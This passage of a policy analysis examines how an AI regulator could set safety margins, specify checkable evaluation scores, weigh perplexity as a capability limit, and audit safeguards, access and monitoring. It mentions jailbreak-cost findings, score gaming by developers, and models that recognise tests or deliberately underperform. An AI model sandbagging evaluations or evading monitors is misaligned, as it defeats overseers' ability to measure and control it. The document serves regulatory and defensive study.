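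The Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), an expert group that publishes standard probability models for engineers, discusses what these failure probabilities mean in *Annex D: Bayesian Interpretation of Probabilities*. One view treats them as purely formal, so a code that assumed more scatter in its loads and allowed a correspondingly higher failure probability would produce the same buildings and be just as good. JCSS prefers to treat the probabilities as degrees of belief, which engineers should update when they get data, but the formal view contains a useful warning for AI. An agency can't take a limit of one in 10,000 from the nuclear industry and apply it to a calculation with quite different assumptions, so it has to set the limit and the assumptions together.

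JCSS also gives a reason for a public body to fix the shape of each distribution. Results can depend heavily on whether an analyst assumes, say, a normal or a lognormal distribution, and choosing between them from data would take unrealistically large samples.

### A margin for an uncertain AI conversion

In an official risk model, the estimated risk takes the place of the load and the legal limit takes the place of the resistance. The limit is a fixed number, so all the uncertainty is in the estimate. Suppose the error in a conversion is lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the true value divided by the estimate follows a normal distribution centred on zero. Suppose also that its standard deviation is 1.15 in natural logs. About two-thirds of true values then lie within a factor of 3.2 of the estimate. To cover the 95th percentile, the agency would multiply the estimate by

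*exp(1.645 × 1.15) ≈ 6.6*

With the $100 million trigger from the earlier example, a developer would have to act once the central estimate of added damage passed about $15 million. At a central estimate of $20 million, the developer would have to act even though the chance that the true figure exceeds $100 million is only about 8 per cent. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), which uses a simple uplift model with highly uncertain parameters, warns that evaluations that are too conservative risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies needlessly.

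The factor of 6.6 applies to the median. The mean of this distribution is 1.9 times the median, so an agency that publishes means needs a factor of only 3.4. An agency should apply the factor to the added damage, not to the attacker's chance of success, because 6.6 times 20 per cent is 132 per cent, and a probability cannot exceed 100 per cent.

A standard deviation of 1.15 may be too low. Murray and colleagues got a 200-fold range from simulated experts for damage from ransomware attacks on small firms. If that range is roughly lognormal, the standard deviation is 1.6 and the factor is 14. But the range covers the whole damage estimate, including the baseline figures, so the conversion accounts for only part of it.

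Matching a building's reliability index of 3.8 would require a much larger safety factor of exp(3.8 × 1.15), or about 79. Engineers face a milder version of this problem with earthquakes. JCSS's *Target Reliability* recommends a lower target where the standard deviation of a load or resistance is more than 40 per cent of its mean, because high reliability then costs too much. For the AI conversion here, it is 166 per cent. However, JCSS also recommends a full cost-benefit analysis where a failure would cost many times more than the structure, and accepts that the analysis may favour not building it. Similarly, an agency could reasonably accept a modest margin for invoice fraud but refuse to rely on one for an engineered epidemic.

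### One margin or three

The agency could apply one overall margin to the result, or separate factors to the score, the uplift and the harm. Suppose the errors in these three quantities are independent and contribute standard deviations of 0.30, 0.90 and 0.65 to the logarithm of the result. The combined standard deviation is √(0.30² + 0.90² + 0.65²) = 1.15, as before.

| Source of error | Standard deviation | Factor covering its own 95th percentile | Factor calibrated to the combined 95th percentile |
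|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.30 | 1.6 | 1.14 |
| Uplift | 0.90 | 4.4 | 3.19 |
| Harm | 0.65 | 2.9 | 1.83 |
| All three multiplied | 1.15 | 21 | 6.6 |

If three teams each choose a cautious factor for their own figure, the combined margin is 21, which covers 99.6 per cent of cases instead of the intended 95. Chemical uncertainty factors can compound in the same way. The calibrated factors in the last column avoid this by dividing the margin among the sources in proportion to their variances. The factor for a source with standard deviation *σ* is exp(1.645 × *σ*² ÷ 1.15).

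For this one pathway, the single margin and the three calibrated factors give the same answer, but their answers differ once the agency has many pathways. A single margin would be too large where the harm is well known, as with a common type of fraud, and too small where a few extreme cases account for most of the harm. Köhler and colleagues found the same kind of fault in the Eurocodes, which apply a single factor to both the weight of snow and the weight of furniture.

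Using separate factors also shows which research is worth funding. If better trials halved the error in uplift, the overall margin would fall from 6.6 to 4.0. Measuring the score perfectly would lower it only to 6.2. Under these assumptions, most of the possible improvement would have to come from research on the conversion.

The score needs a second adjustment because it is usually too low, and a factor for random error does not correct that. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating capability results as lower bounds, since prompts or tools the testers did not think of could bring out more dangerous behaviour. EN 1990 has a separate correction for known differences between test samples and real structures, such as size and moisture, and an AI agency should also keep the two adjustments separate.

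### What buildings have that AI lacks

Engineers can weigh a floor, measure snow every winter and pull thousands of steel samples apart. They also put up many similar buildings under the same rules, so a factor that was much too small would show up as collapses. An AI agency would have few outcomes to learn from, and would have to estimate even the standard deviation of 1.15 by judgement. If the true value were 1.6, the factor of 6.6 would cover 88 per cent of cases instead of 95, and people might not notice for years.

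Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts for *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* and reached a similar view of older engineering methods. Nuclear and aerospace engineers can specify and bound the ways their systems fail, but nobody can do that for a general-purpose AI system in an open-ended environment. Cybersecurity frameworks are a closer match, but their designers assumed human attackers whose characteristics stay fairly stable.

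A storm hits strong and weak roofs alike, so a design code can accept that a few designs fall short of the target. Criminals, however, adapt and will look for the pathway that the official model underestimates most. If ten pathways have independent errors and each has a margin that covers 95 per cent of cases, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one margin is too small. To be 95 per cent sure that all ten are large enough, the agency would need a factor of about 19 on each instead of 6.6.

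The method is therefore most useful to an AI agency for keeping its caution consistent and visible. The agency can show that two pathways have the same margin relative to the stated uncertainty, which lets a developer or legislator argue about that uncertainty directly. But the public could learn much less about real outcomes from an index of 1.645, which corresponds to the 95th percentile, than it can from an index of 3.8 for buildings.

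### Design assisted by testing

EN 1990 lets engineers design a structure partly from tests when the standard calculations don't fit it, when a builder will use many similar components, or when a builder wants to check an assumption. This is called design assisted by testing. The result has to reach the same reliability as an ordinary design, and the engineer has to allow for the small number of tests.

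Before testing starts, the engineer should agree a plan with the testing organisation. The plan covers the purpose, the choice of samples, the loads, the measurements and how to evaluate them, and a prediction of how the samples will fail. If the samples behave very differently from the prediction, somebody has to look for an explanation, which may mean more tests or a new model.

Testing only a few samples greatly reduces the characteristic strength an engineer can use. If the samples have a mean strength *m* and a standard deviation of *V* times the mean, the characteristic strength is *m(1 − kV)*. When *V* is known only from the tests, *k* is 3.37 for three tests, 1.92 for ten and 1.64 for an unlimited number. With a mean of 100 and a *V* of 10 per cent, the characteristic strength is 66 after three tests and 81 after ten. The engineer should also assume that *V* is at least 10 per cent,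 so that three samples that happen to agree closely don't produce a high characteristic strength.

A developer might want this route for an AI model that the official conversion fits badly, such as one built only for biology. It would agree a plan with the agency, predict the results, recruit participants who resemble the attackers in the pathway, and measure uplift in several separate trials. Suppose the typical trial finds that the AI model multiplies the chance of success by 1.5, and the natural logs of the results have a standard deviation of 0.4. The same values of *k* apply, but they now raise the estimate, because higher uplift means higher risk. After three trials, the official uplift would be 1.5 × exp(3.37 × 0.4), or 5.8. Ten trials with the same typical result and spread would give 3.2.

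Ten trials the size of Hong and colleagues' eight-week trial would be too much for most releases. Under EN 1990, *k* for three tests falls from 3.37 to 1.89 when engineers already know the spread from comparable tests. If the agency pooled every developer's trials and published the usual spread, and that spread were also 0.4, three trials would be enough to bring the official uplift down to 3.2.

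Test results under EN 1990 are valid only for the specifications and loads that the tests covered. Trial results for an AI model would likewise apply only to the version tested, with the tools it had in the trials and users as skilled as the participants. A developer that later gave the model new tools would have to test again or go back to the official conversion.

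## Making evaluation scores checkable

In an official risk model, the agency has fixed almost everything except the test score, so a developer who wants a lower result has to lower the score, honestly or otherwise. A score reported only as "60 per cent on the hacking test" is too vague to use. If an AI model has a 60 per cent chance of solving each task on each attempt, and gets four attempts, it will score about 13 per cent if all four must succeed and 97 per cent if one success is enough. The input specification has to settle such choices in advance and give an outsider enough detail to repeat the measurement.

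### What the developer would have to report

| Item | What to record | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | A digital fingerprint of the model file, the standing instructions and any safety filters | The company tests one version and releases another |
| Task set | Version number, number of tasks, known errors in the answers | Two companies take different tests under one name |
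| Tools and scaffolding | The software the model can use, and the program that passes it tasks and runs its commands | The model fails tasks that it could do with ordinary tools |
| Attempts | Tries per task, and how they count | Companies choose the most flattering way of counting |
| Compute budget | Limits on time, money and tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) | The model runs out before it finishes |
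| Elicitation effort | Hours, prompts and extra training spent on getting the model's best performance | A careless tester gets a reassuringly low score |
| Grading rule | How to count refusals, crashes and partial answers | The same outputs give different scores |
| Raw logs | Every run, including abandoned ones | Nobody can regrade the answers or find discarded runs |

Private testers already publish much of the information needed to check a score. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes the firm's testing parameters, prompts and methods for extracting answers. It lists Terminal-Bench 4.0 as a current test and Terminal-Bench 2.1 as a legacy one, so "a Terminal-Bench score" could refer to either version.

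The grading rule matters most when a model refuses to answer. In its safety report on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI counts refusals as successes, assuming that the model could have done the task. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, calls this a defensible choice about which error to prefer, but says OpenAI does not distinguish it from a technical decision. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026), a test of twelve leading models, counts refusals as failures. Suppose a model solves 24 of 40 tasks, refuses six and fails ten. Its score is 60 per cent if refusals count as failures, 75 per cent if they count as successes, and 71 per cent if the grader leaves them out. If the trigger is 65 per cent, the model stays below it only when refusals count as failures.

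For dangerous abilities, OpenAI's rule is the safer default, although testing a version of the model that doesn't refuse would be better. The choice of rule doesn't always change the result. When *Artificiality's First Exam* treated some models' non-answers as missing instead of wrong, its main correlation stayed at −0.79.

The same paper argues for recording budgets on the grounds that "an examinee is a pair model and budget". One model it tested, Claude Sonnet 5, answered the first 54 questions with a limit of 8,000 tokens and the rest with 16,000. Larger budgets would have made no noticeable difference on this test, but an agency can't assume the same for tests of hacking or biology. It could require developers to keep raising the budget until the score levels off, and to report the score at each budget.

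Some failures come from errors in the test. About 6.5 per cent of the questions in MMLU, a well-known knowledge test, contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93 per cent, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. On a 40-task test, three wrong answer keys could move a score by 7.5 points. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) describes a way to screen for such errors. Before attributing a failure to the model, the testers check whether its answer matches the official one after reordering the numbers, flipping a sign or changing the units. They also need independent support for the official answer, either from a new derivation or from several leading models reaching the same answer. An agency would want to run these checks before a test takes effect, because a developer facing a pause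 will look for faulty questions.

### Ceilings and floors

A separate rule needs to set the number of attempts. If a model has a chance *p* of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, and its chance of succeeding every time is *p*^*k*. With *p* at 60 per cent and four attempts, these chances are 97 and 13 per cent.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this gap on 544 questions that people find easy, grouped into families of four related prompts. The five best of 18 models got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try. All five reached 100 per cent when any success within a family counted (the ceiling), but their average fell to 85.8 per cent when they had to succeed consistently across repeated runs and close variants (the floor). Across all 18 models, the gap between ceiling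 and floor ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Google, which ran the study, wants developers to raise the floor so that customers can rely on the models.

A regulator worried about misuse often needs the ceiling instead, because a criminal who can retry unnoticed only has to succeed once. *How good is Mythos?* explains that Claude Mythos Preview was the first AI model to finish a 32-step hacking exercise run by Britain's AI Security Institute, meaning that it completed every step in at least one of ten attempts. A single attempt could easily have missed this ability. But if a failed attempt would alert the defenders, the single-try success rate is closer to the attacker's actual chance of success.

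The rule for counting a task as solved also has to match the one assumed when converting scores to uplift. SaferAI asked its experts about tasks that an AI model solves more than nine times in ten. If a developer reported every task that its AI model had solved once in ten tries, the official risk model would assign that AI model far more uplift than the experts' estimates justify.

### Twenty-four tasks out of forty

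Even a perfectly specified test leaves some uncertainty. Suppose a model solves 24 of 40 tasks, or 60 per cent, and the tasks are a fair sample of the kind of hacking the agency cares about. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 40), or 7.7 percentage points. The 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, from roughly 45 to 75 per cent.

If the trigger is a score of 65 per cent, the estimate is below it but the upper bound is above it, so the law has to specify which of the two to compare with the trigger.

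| | Estimate counts | Upper bound counts |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks out of 40 that meet the trigger | 26 | 20 |
| Chance of clearing a model that would really solve 70% | 19% | 0.2% |
| Chance of stopping a model that would really solve 55% | 13% | 79% |

If the estimate counts, the public bears more of the uncertainty, because about a fifth of models well over the trigger will score below it. If the upper bound counts, most of the burden moves to the developer, who may have to act on a model that is safely under the trigger. The developer can reduce that burden by running a larger test. If its model solved 240 of 400 tasks, the score would still be 60 per cent, but the upper bound would drop to 64.8, just under the trigger. The upper bound is therefore the better rule where a larger test is available, since it rewards thorough testing, but it is harsh where only 40 good tasks exist, as with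 Cybench. An agency that uses the upper bound should also leave score error out of its safety factor, to avoid counting the same error twice.

The agency should count tasks, not attempts, when it calculates the interval. Running the same 40 tasks ten times is not the same as running 400 different tasks. If the model solves the same 24 every time, the repeats show that its results are stable but add no evidence about how it would do on other tasks.

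The uncertainty interval around a score can be asymmetrical. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0 on an index that combines many tests, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4. The upper end is nearly twice as far from the estimate as the lower end, so a standard margin of "plus or minus three" would make the cautious figure, the upper end, too low.

All of this assumes that the developer reports every run. If a model's true rate were 60 per cent and the developer ran five separate 40-task tests but submitted only the lowest result, it would report about 51 per cent on average. Developers should therefore have to register each official run before it starts, as with their uplift studies.

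### Ways to check a score

A regulator can check a score most directly by running the test itself. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Office has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models, including the power to demand documents and carry out its own evaluations. Testing before release is voluntary in Britain, and Martino Lena notes that Anthropic did not give the AI Security Institute early access to Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic has since said that it will bring in outside evaluators from several organisations. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give them access comparable to that of the company's internal risk teams.

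Depth of access matters as much as the right to test. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a commentary from 2024, argued that evaluators with shallow access could miss dangerous abilities that users would later bring out with more time and better techniques. It contrasted shallow access with the access given by Google DeepMind, which had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off. A regulator that can use only the public product measures the AI model and its safeguards together. If the official risk model also has a separate factor for safeguards, it will count them twice.

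Held-out tasks, which the developer has never seen, guard against models that learned the answers in training. Google published only about a fifth of the prompts in *Humanity's First Exam*. An agency could compare a model's scores on public and held-out tasks of similar difficulty, but small tests give weak evidence here too. A fall from 70 per cent on 40 public tasks to 55 per cent on 40 held-out ones is only about 1.4 standard errors, which would justify a closer look but not an accusation against the developer.

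Repeat runs catch errors and some kinds of cheating. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a second run will rarely match the first exactly, even without errors or cheating. The specification should state how large a difference calls for an investigation. It should also let the auditor read the logs, where they may find that a tool crashed, that a grader misread an answer, or that the model found the solution online.

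### What attestation proves

Attestation lets anyone check a test run without trusting whoever carried it out. The developer publishes a cryptographic hash of the model file, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes. The agency does the same for the test program and its tasks. A processor with a protected area loads both files, computes their hashes, runs the test and signs the result with a key built into the chip. Anyone can then check the signature and compare the hashes. The developer and the agency don't have to show each other the model or the tasks. A purely cryptographic proof can replace the trusted chip, but for a large model it takes far more computation than running the test.

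If the hardware is sound, attestation proves that a particular model, given a particular test, produced a particular score. It doesn't prove that the developer released the same model, unless somebody checks the model's hash again on the servers that customers use. It also doesn't reveal undisclosed earlier runs, or show that the tools, prompts and budget let the model perform as well as it can. The agency can write those settings into the signed test program, but it still has to choose them well.

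The larger problem is that even a signed score may not reflect the danger. A written biology test, for example, may be a poor guide to what novices can do in the laboratory, as the trial by Hong and colleagues suggested. Trials of that kind, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls threat simulations, come closer to measuring the danger. Attestation could confirm which model the participants used, but the agency would still need people to watch the participants and check their work.

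Models can also recognise that they are being tested, or perform below their ability. An attested run would record the low score accurately and carry a valid signature, so testers would have to look for the problem themselves, for instance by varying the setting or training the model further to see whether a hidden ability appears.

### The perplexity debate

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a measure that avoids many of these complications. Perplexity is a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its logarithm, also called the loss, is

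*log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token)*

where *N* is the number of tokens in the text and *p* is the probability that the model gave to each one before seeing it. Lower is better. A tester needs no tools, human graders or repeated attempts, only a fixed text and the raw model as it stands after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on November 22, argued that OpenAI and its rivals should use perplexity to compare models and inform shared safety standards. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also proposed common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would commit not to cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. On November 30, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, backed limits on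 how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. There is a good case for using perplexity because loss has held up as a gauge of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete, as *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out.

Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calling loss an excellent research tool but identifying three drawbacks to using it as a limit. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Developers can shift the figure by changing how they set up training or format the test. And a limit on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

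The figures for OpenAI's models, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) collected from Kaplan's article, support the first point. The index in the table is Anthropic's own combination of capability tests. The two limits, a loss below 0.89 and an index above 140, are invented.

| Model | Loss | Capability index | Crosses the loss limit? | Crosses the index limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | No | No |
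| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | No | Yes |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 | No | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | Yes | No |

The loss limit would block GPT-4.5 but allow two models that scored higher on the index. The index also has problems, because its results came from different evaluation set-ups, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). But the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3, which have almost the same loss, is hard to explain by test settings alone.

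A study of open-weight models, which anyone can download, gives an idea of how fast a cap on perplexity would loosen. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov analysed 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch AI's index rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52 per cent of the rate at the open-weight frontier (95 per cent interval 35 to 75). Ivanov doubts that this result can be assumed to carry over to the leading companies, but if it does, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. In an official risk model, a fixed conversion from perplexity to uplift would be too lenient by a wider margin each year.

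Log-perplexities are hard to compare directly across companies because companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give a passage the same probability, with a total loss of 900. If one splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, their log-perplexities are 0.90 and 0.72. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, noted that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look closer to a limit that didn't adjust for this. OpenAI staff correctly answered that the adjustment is easy, because a tester can divide the total loss by the number of characters rather than tokens.

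Deliberate gaming is harder to fix. Ivanov points out that a model that gives the letter Z no chance of appearing has infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, however capable the model is. An agency would catch that, but subtler versions may exist. Replying to a commenter who raised the same objection, Davidmanheim thought perplexity was harder to game than most plausible alternatives, though easy to sabotage on a known dataset. An agency could make sabotage harder by testing on several kinds of fresh, unpublished text. Ivanov's perplexities on web text, code and miscellaneous data correlated strongly, so a model that did unusually badly on one of them would stand out. A developer that made its model slightly worse at predicting everything might still escape notice.

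OpenAI's published figures would not meet the specification above. OpenAI measured them on a held-out set of its own code, so outsiders can't rerun the test. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. General measures of capability have not shown a matching acceleration. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that the test set is small. The post's author doubts Ord's explanation. A regulator with access to the raw models could check it by testing them on its own text.

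Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including a model's overall capability and its ability to evade monitoring, with outside evaluators inside the companies. These measures are more directly related to the danger than perplexity is, but each needs the full list of settings in the first table. Perplexity could still be useful earlier, because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. An agency could use it, as some laws use training compute, to decide which models to test closely before reinforcement learning has finished.

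## Checking the inputs that are not test scores

Two AI models with the same test score can pose very different risks. In the invented example from earlier sections, a model that all 100 criminal groups can use freely adds $140 million of expected damage a year. If identity checks and safeguards keep out 90 of those groups, a model with the same score adds $14 million.

Real safeguards differ by at least this much. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the nonprofit research group FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four leading models. It estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, a reusable method that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. The cost was under $300 for two of the models. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for the other two, and estimated that finding one with its tools would cost more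 than $14,000.

An official risk model therefore needs information about how a developer releases and protects its AI model, as well as what the AI model can do.

| Input | What to measure | Evidence | Who can check | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access terms | Share of accounts with a verified owner; tools each customer can use | Account records, access settings | Auditor, including by test purchases | Verified customers can resell access |
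| Number of users | Active accounts and volume of use, including by staff | Billing and compute records | Auditor | One account may serve thousands of people |
| Open weights | Whether anyone can download the model | The download page | Anyone | A closed model may leak later |
| Misuse safeguards | Successes, attempts and time spent in staged attacks | Full logs of the attacks | Outside testers | Criminals may use methods that nobody tried |
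| Security against theft | People and machines able to copy the model; results of staged break-ins | Access logs, test reports | Auditor with security clearance | A hostile state may be more skilled than the testers |
| Monitoring and response | Share of planted misuse caught; hours until the developer cuts off access | Unannounced drills | Auditor | Planted cases may be easier to spot than real ones |
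| Incident counts | Incidents per unit of use, with the detection rate | Incident reports, logs | Regulator and auditor | Better monitoring finds more incidents |

### Fixed assumptions and a reported inventory

The US Department of Energy already combines official assumptions with a physical quantity that each site reports. Its *Hazard Categorization of DOE Nuclear Facilities* (2018) sorts nuclear sites by how far an accident's serious effects could reach: beyond the site (category 1), across the site (category 2) or only nearby (category 3). Sites below category 3 are exempt from a set of federal safety requirements.

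The department calculates a threshold quantity for each radioactive substance. For category 3, this is the amount that, if released, would give a person 30 metres away a dose of 10 rem, twice the yearly limit for American radiation workers. The department fixes the assumptions about what share of the material escapes, how much it disperses and how fast the person breathes. The site divides the amount it holds of each substance by that substance's threshold and adds up the results. A total of 1 or more puts the site in the category.

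The category 3 threshold is 16,000 curies (a unit of radioactivity) for tritium and 290 for cobalt-60. For a site with 8,000 curies of tritium and 174 of cobalt-60, the calculation is

*8,000/16,000 + 174/290 = 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1*

Neither material reaches its threshold alone, but the two together put the site in category 3. The category 2 thresholds are much higher, at 300,000 and 258,000 curies, and the two amounts, as fractions of those thresholds, add up to only 0.03.

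Some of the detailed rules would suit AI too. A site whose stock varies has to use its maximum, and a developer could report its peak use and most permissive settings. When a site analyses possible accidents, it first assumes that its protective controls are absent. An AI agency could calculate the risk first without safeguards and then with them, which would show how much the result depends on the safeguards working.

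A site can also ask for a different release assumption if its material is in a safer form. For phosphorus-32, this can raise the threshold from 12 curies to as much as 600. But the site generally can't change the other assumptions, and the Department of Energy has to approve any move below category 3.

Adding ratios works only partly for AI. Expected damages from different pathways add up, as radiation doses from different materials do, but the inputs within one AI pathway multiply. If an agency added a ratio for the number of users to a ratio for the test score, a popular but harmless model could reach the trigger.

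### Access, users and open weights

The number of users is easy to audit but is often a poor guide to misuse. If the same 100 criminal groups can get into two services, the risk from this pathway differs little even if one service has a million customers and the other has ten million. The access terms matter more, and an auditor could test them by trying to open accounts with false details and checking whether banned customers can return.

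A model with no public users can still cause harm, so *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says auditors should cover companies' internal use of their models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledges that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. An official count of users should therefore include the developer's own staff and the AI agents it runs.

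The easiest input to check is whether a model has open weights. Once people have downloaded the model, the developer can't recall the copies, ban their users or see what they do with them. Users can also retrain a copy to stop it refusing requests. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that even low-skill attackers got past the built-in safeguards of the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro 98 to 100 per cent of the time. An agency should probably give built-in safeguards no credit once the weights are public.

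Open models also complicate the baseline for other developers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that two leading open models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months. If the baseline is a world with little or no AI, as in SaferAI's method, the risk estimate for a new model includes help that criminals can already get free. If the baseline includes every model already available, a new open model that matches the others adds almost nothing to the estimate, and neither does the next one. The agency has to choose one baseline for all developers, because each developer would prefer the one that makes its own figure smaller.

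### Three hundred failed attacks

Suppose outside testers make 300 independent attempts to get past a model's safeguards, and all of them fail. The 3/*n* rule, applied earlier to years without an epidemic, gives a 95 per cent upper bound of 3/300, or 1 per cent, on the success rate. If the rate were 1 per cent, all 300 attempts would fail only about 5 per cent of the time. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the same rule to surgeons who had seen more than about 30 cases without a particular complication.

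The 1 per cent is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and criminals can try again, so the agency also needs to know how many attempts a group can make before the developer shuts it out. If each group can make *k* attempts, the share of groups that get in is 1 − 0.99^*k*, and the agency multiplies the $140 million increase by that share.

| Attempts per group | Share of groups that get in | Added yearly damage | Passes the $100m trigger? |
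|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | $1.4m | No |
| 20 | 18% | $25m | No |
| 100 | 63% | $89m | No |
| 200 | 87% | $121m | Yes |

The developer reaches the trigger at about 125 attempts per group. The outcome can therefore depend on how quickly it bans suspicious accounts, which the 300 staged attacks didn't measure.

The table also assumes that each group has to find its own jailbreak. If one group finds a reusable jailbreak and shares it, all 100 groups can use it. With 20 attempts each, the groups make 2,000 attempts in total, and if each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, at least one success is almost certain. To be 95 per cent confident that the chance of any success in 2,000 attempts is below 5 per cent, testers would need to make about 117,000 attempts without a success.

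FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts, so automated testing can reach such numbers. But its software built the attacks by recombining known techniques, and variations on one idea are not independent attempts. For some models, attackers with expertise could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. The upper bound covers only attacks like those the testers tried. If the testers all wrote in English, for instance, their failed attacks are weak evidence that attacks in other languages would also fail.

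The agency also needs a rule for cases where an attack succeeds and the developer then fixes the weakness. One success in 300 attempts raises the upper bound to about 1.6 per cent. The developer shouldn't be able to delete that attempt after the fix and report 299 failed attacks. It would need 300 new failed attacks against the repaired version to get back to 1 per cent.

### Measuring the attacker's time

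*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* measures how much safeguards delay novice attackers with less than $30,000 to spend. The developer pays skilled testers to get answers to a set of harmful requests and records how long each tester takes. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account after a ban, and the developer adds this time to the total.

The safety case then assumes that an attacker who spends the extra time gets the same help as from an unprotected model. Suppose 20 days of work with an unprotected model gives a novice a 5 per cent chance of success, and getting past the safeguards takes another 40 days, so the same 5 per cent chance takes 60 days. If 60 per cent of novices would persist for 20 days but only 15 per cent for 60 days, the safeguards cut the expected number of successes per 100 novices from 3 to 0.75.

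This is more informative than a success rate, because a safeguard that an attacker can eventually beat may still deter most people. The developer's tests supply only the 40-day figure. Experts have to estimate how many people try, how long they persist and how much damage they do, so in an official risk model the agency would supply those figures. The method also assumes that the AI model and its safeguards affect risk only through the attacker's time. A novice can spend money instead of time by buying a working jailbreak, so the testers should be allowed to buy one too.

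### When credit for safeguards should lapse

The Department of Energy lets a site leave radioactive material out of its total if the material is in sealed capsules that meet set standards for resisting heat and impact. The site can exclude the material only while it keeps records showing that each capsule still meets those standards. If 58 of the 174 curies of cobalt-60 in the example above are in such capsules, the total falls from 1.1 to 0.9, which is below category 3. If the capsules deteriorate and the site can't repair them promptly, it may have to count the cobalt again and return to category 3.

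Credit for AI safeguards should lapse in a similar way. Safeguards depend on a particular version of the model, its filters and the rules for banning users, and a new jailbreak can defeat them even if the developer changes nothing. In the invented example with 20 attempts per group, losing the credit would raise the added damage from $25 million to the full $140 million. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings list the conditions under which they hold, and that they lapse automatically when key conditions fail. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* asks developers to plan regular reassessments and to include safeguards that keep the others effective.

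An agency should not withdraw credit after every change, because the developer in the example safety case updates its filters every 24 hours to block newly found jailbreaks. The agency could let routine updates keep their credit if earlier attacks still fail when rerun automatically, and require new outside testing when the developer changes the model, gives it new tools or relaxes its access rules. Attestation could confirm that the filters in use are the ones the testers attacked.

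The time allowed for repairs should depend on the pathway. The example safety case gives the developer one month. In its simulation, the yearly risk passes the limit three months after a universal jailbreak appears, because novices need a long time to carry out the attack. A month would be far too long for an attack that takes a few days, and the safety case does not solve that problem.

### Theft, monitoring and incidents

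Thieves who copy a model's weights escape the developer's filters, bans and monitoring. An auditor can count the people and machines with access to the weights and arrange staged break-ins, but there is no settled way to estimate the probability of theft from the results. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), based on a survey of experts, ranks developing audit protocols for AI companies and their systems among the ten most important tasks in AI security.

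The agency would therefore have to set the conversion by judgement. Suppose it puts the yearly chance of theft at 10 per cent and assumes a theft would give all 100 groups unrestricted use of the model. For the developer whose safeguards hold the added damage to $25 million, a theft would add another $115 million. A tenth of that is about $11 million, which brings the total to roughly $37 million.

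An auditor can test monitoring by planting examples of misuse and timing the response. But AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch bad behaviour are weakening, so a detection rate measured on an old model may overstate the rate for a new one.

Regulators need a developer's detection rate to interpret its incident count. Suppose one developer reports 6 incidents and catches 20 per cent of the misuse planted to test its monitoring, while another reports 16 and catches 80 per cent. If real misuse is as easy to detect as the planted cases, the first had about 30 incidents and the second about 20. Using the raw counts in an official model would penalise the second developer, which has better monitoring and less misuse.

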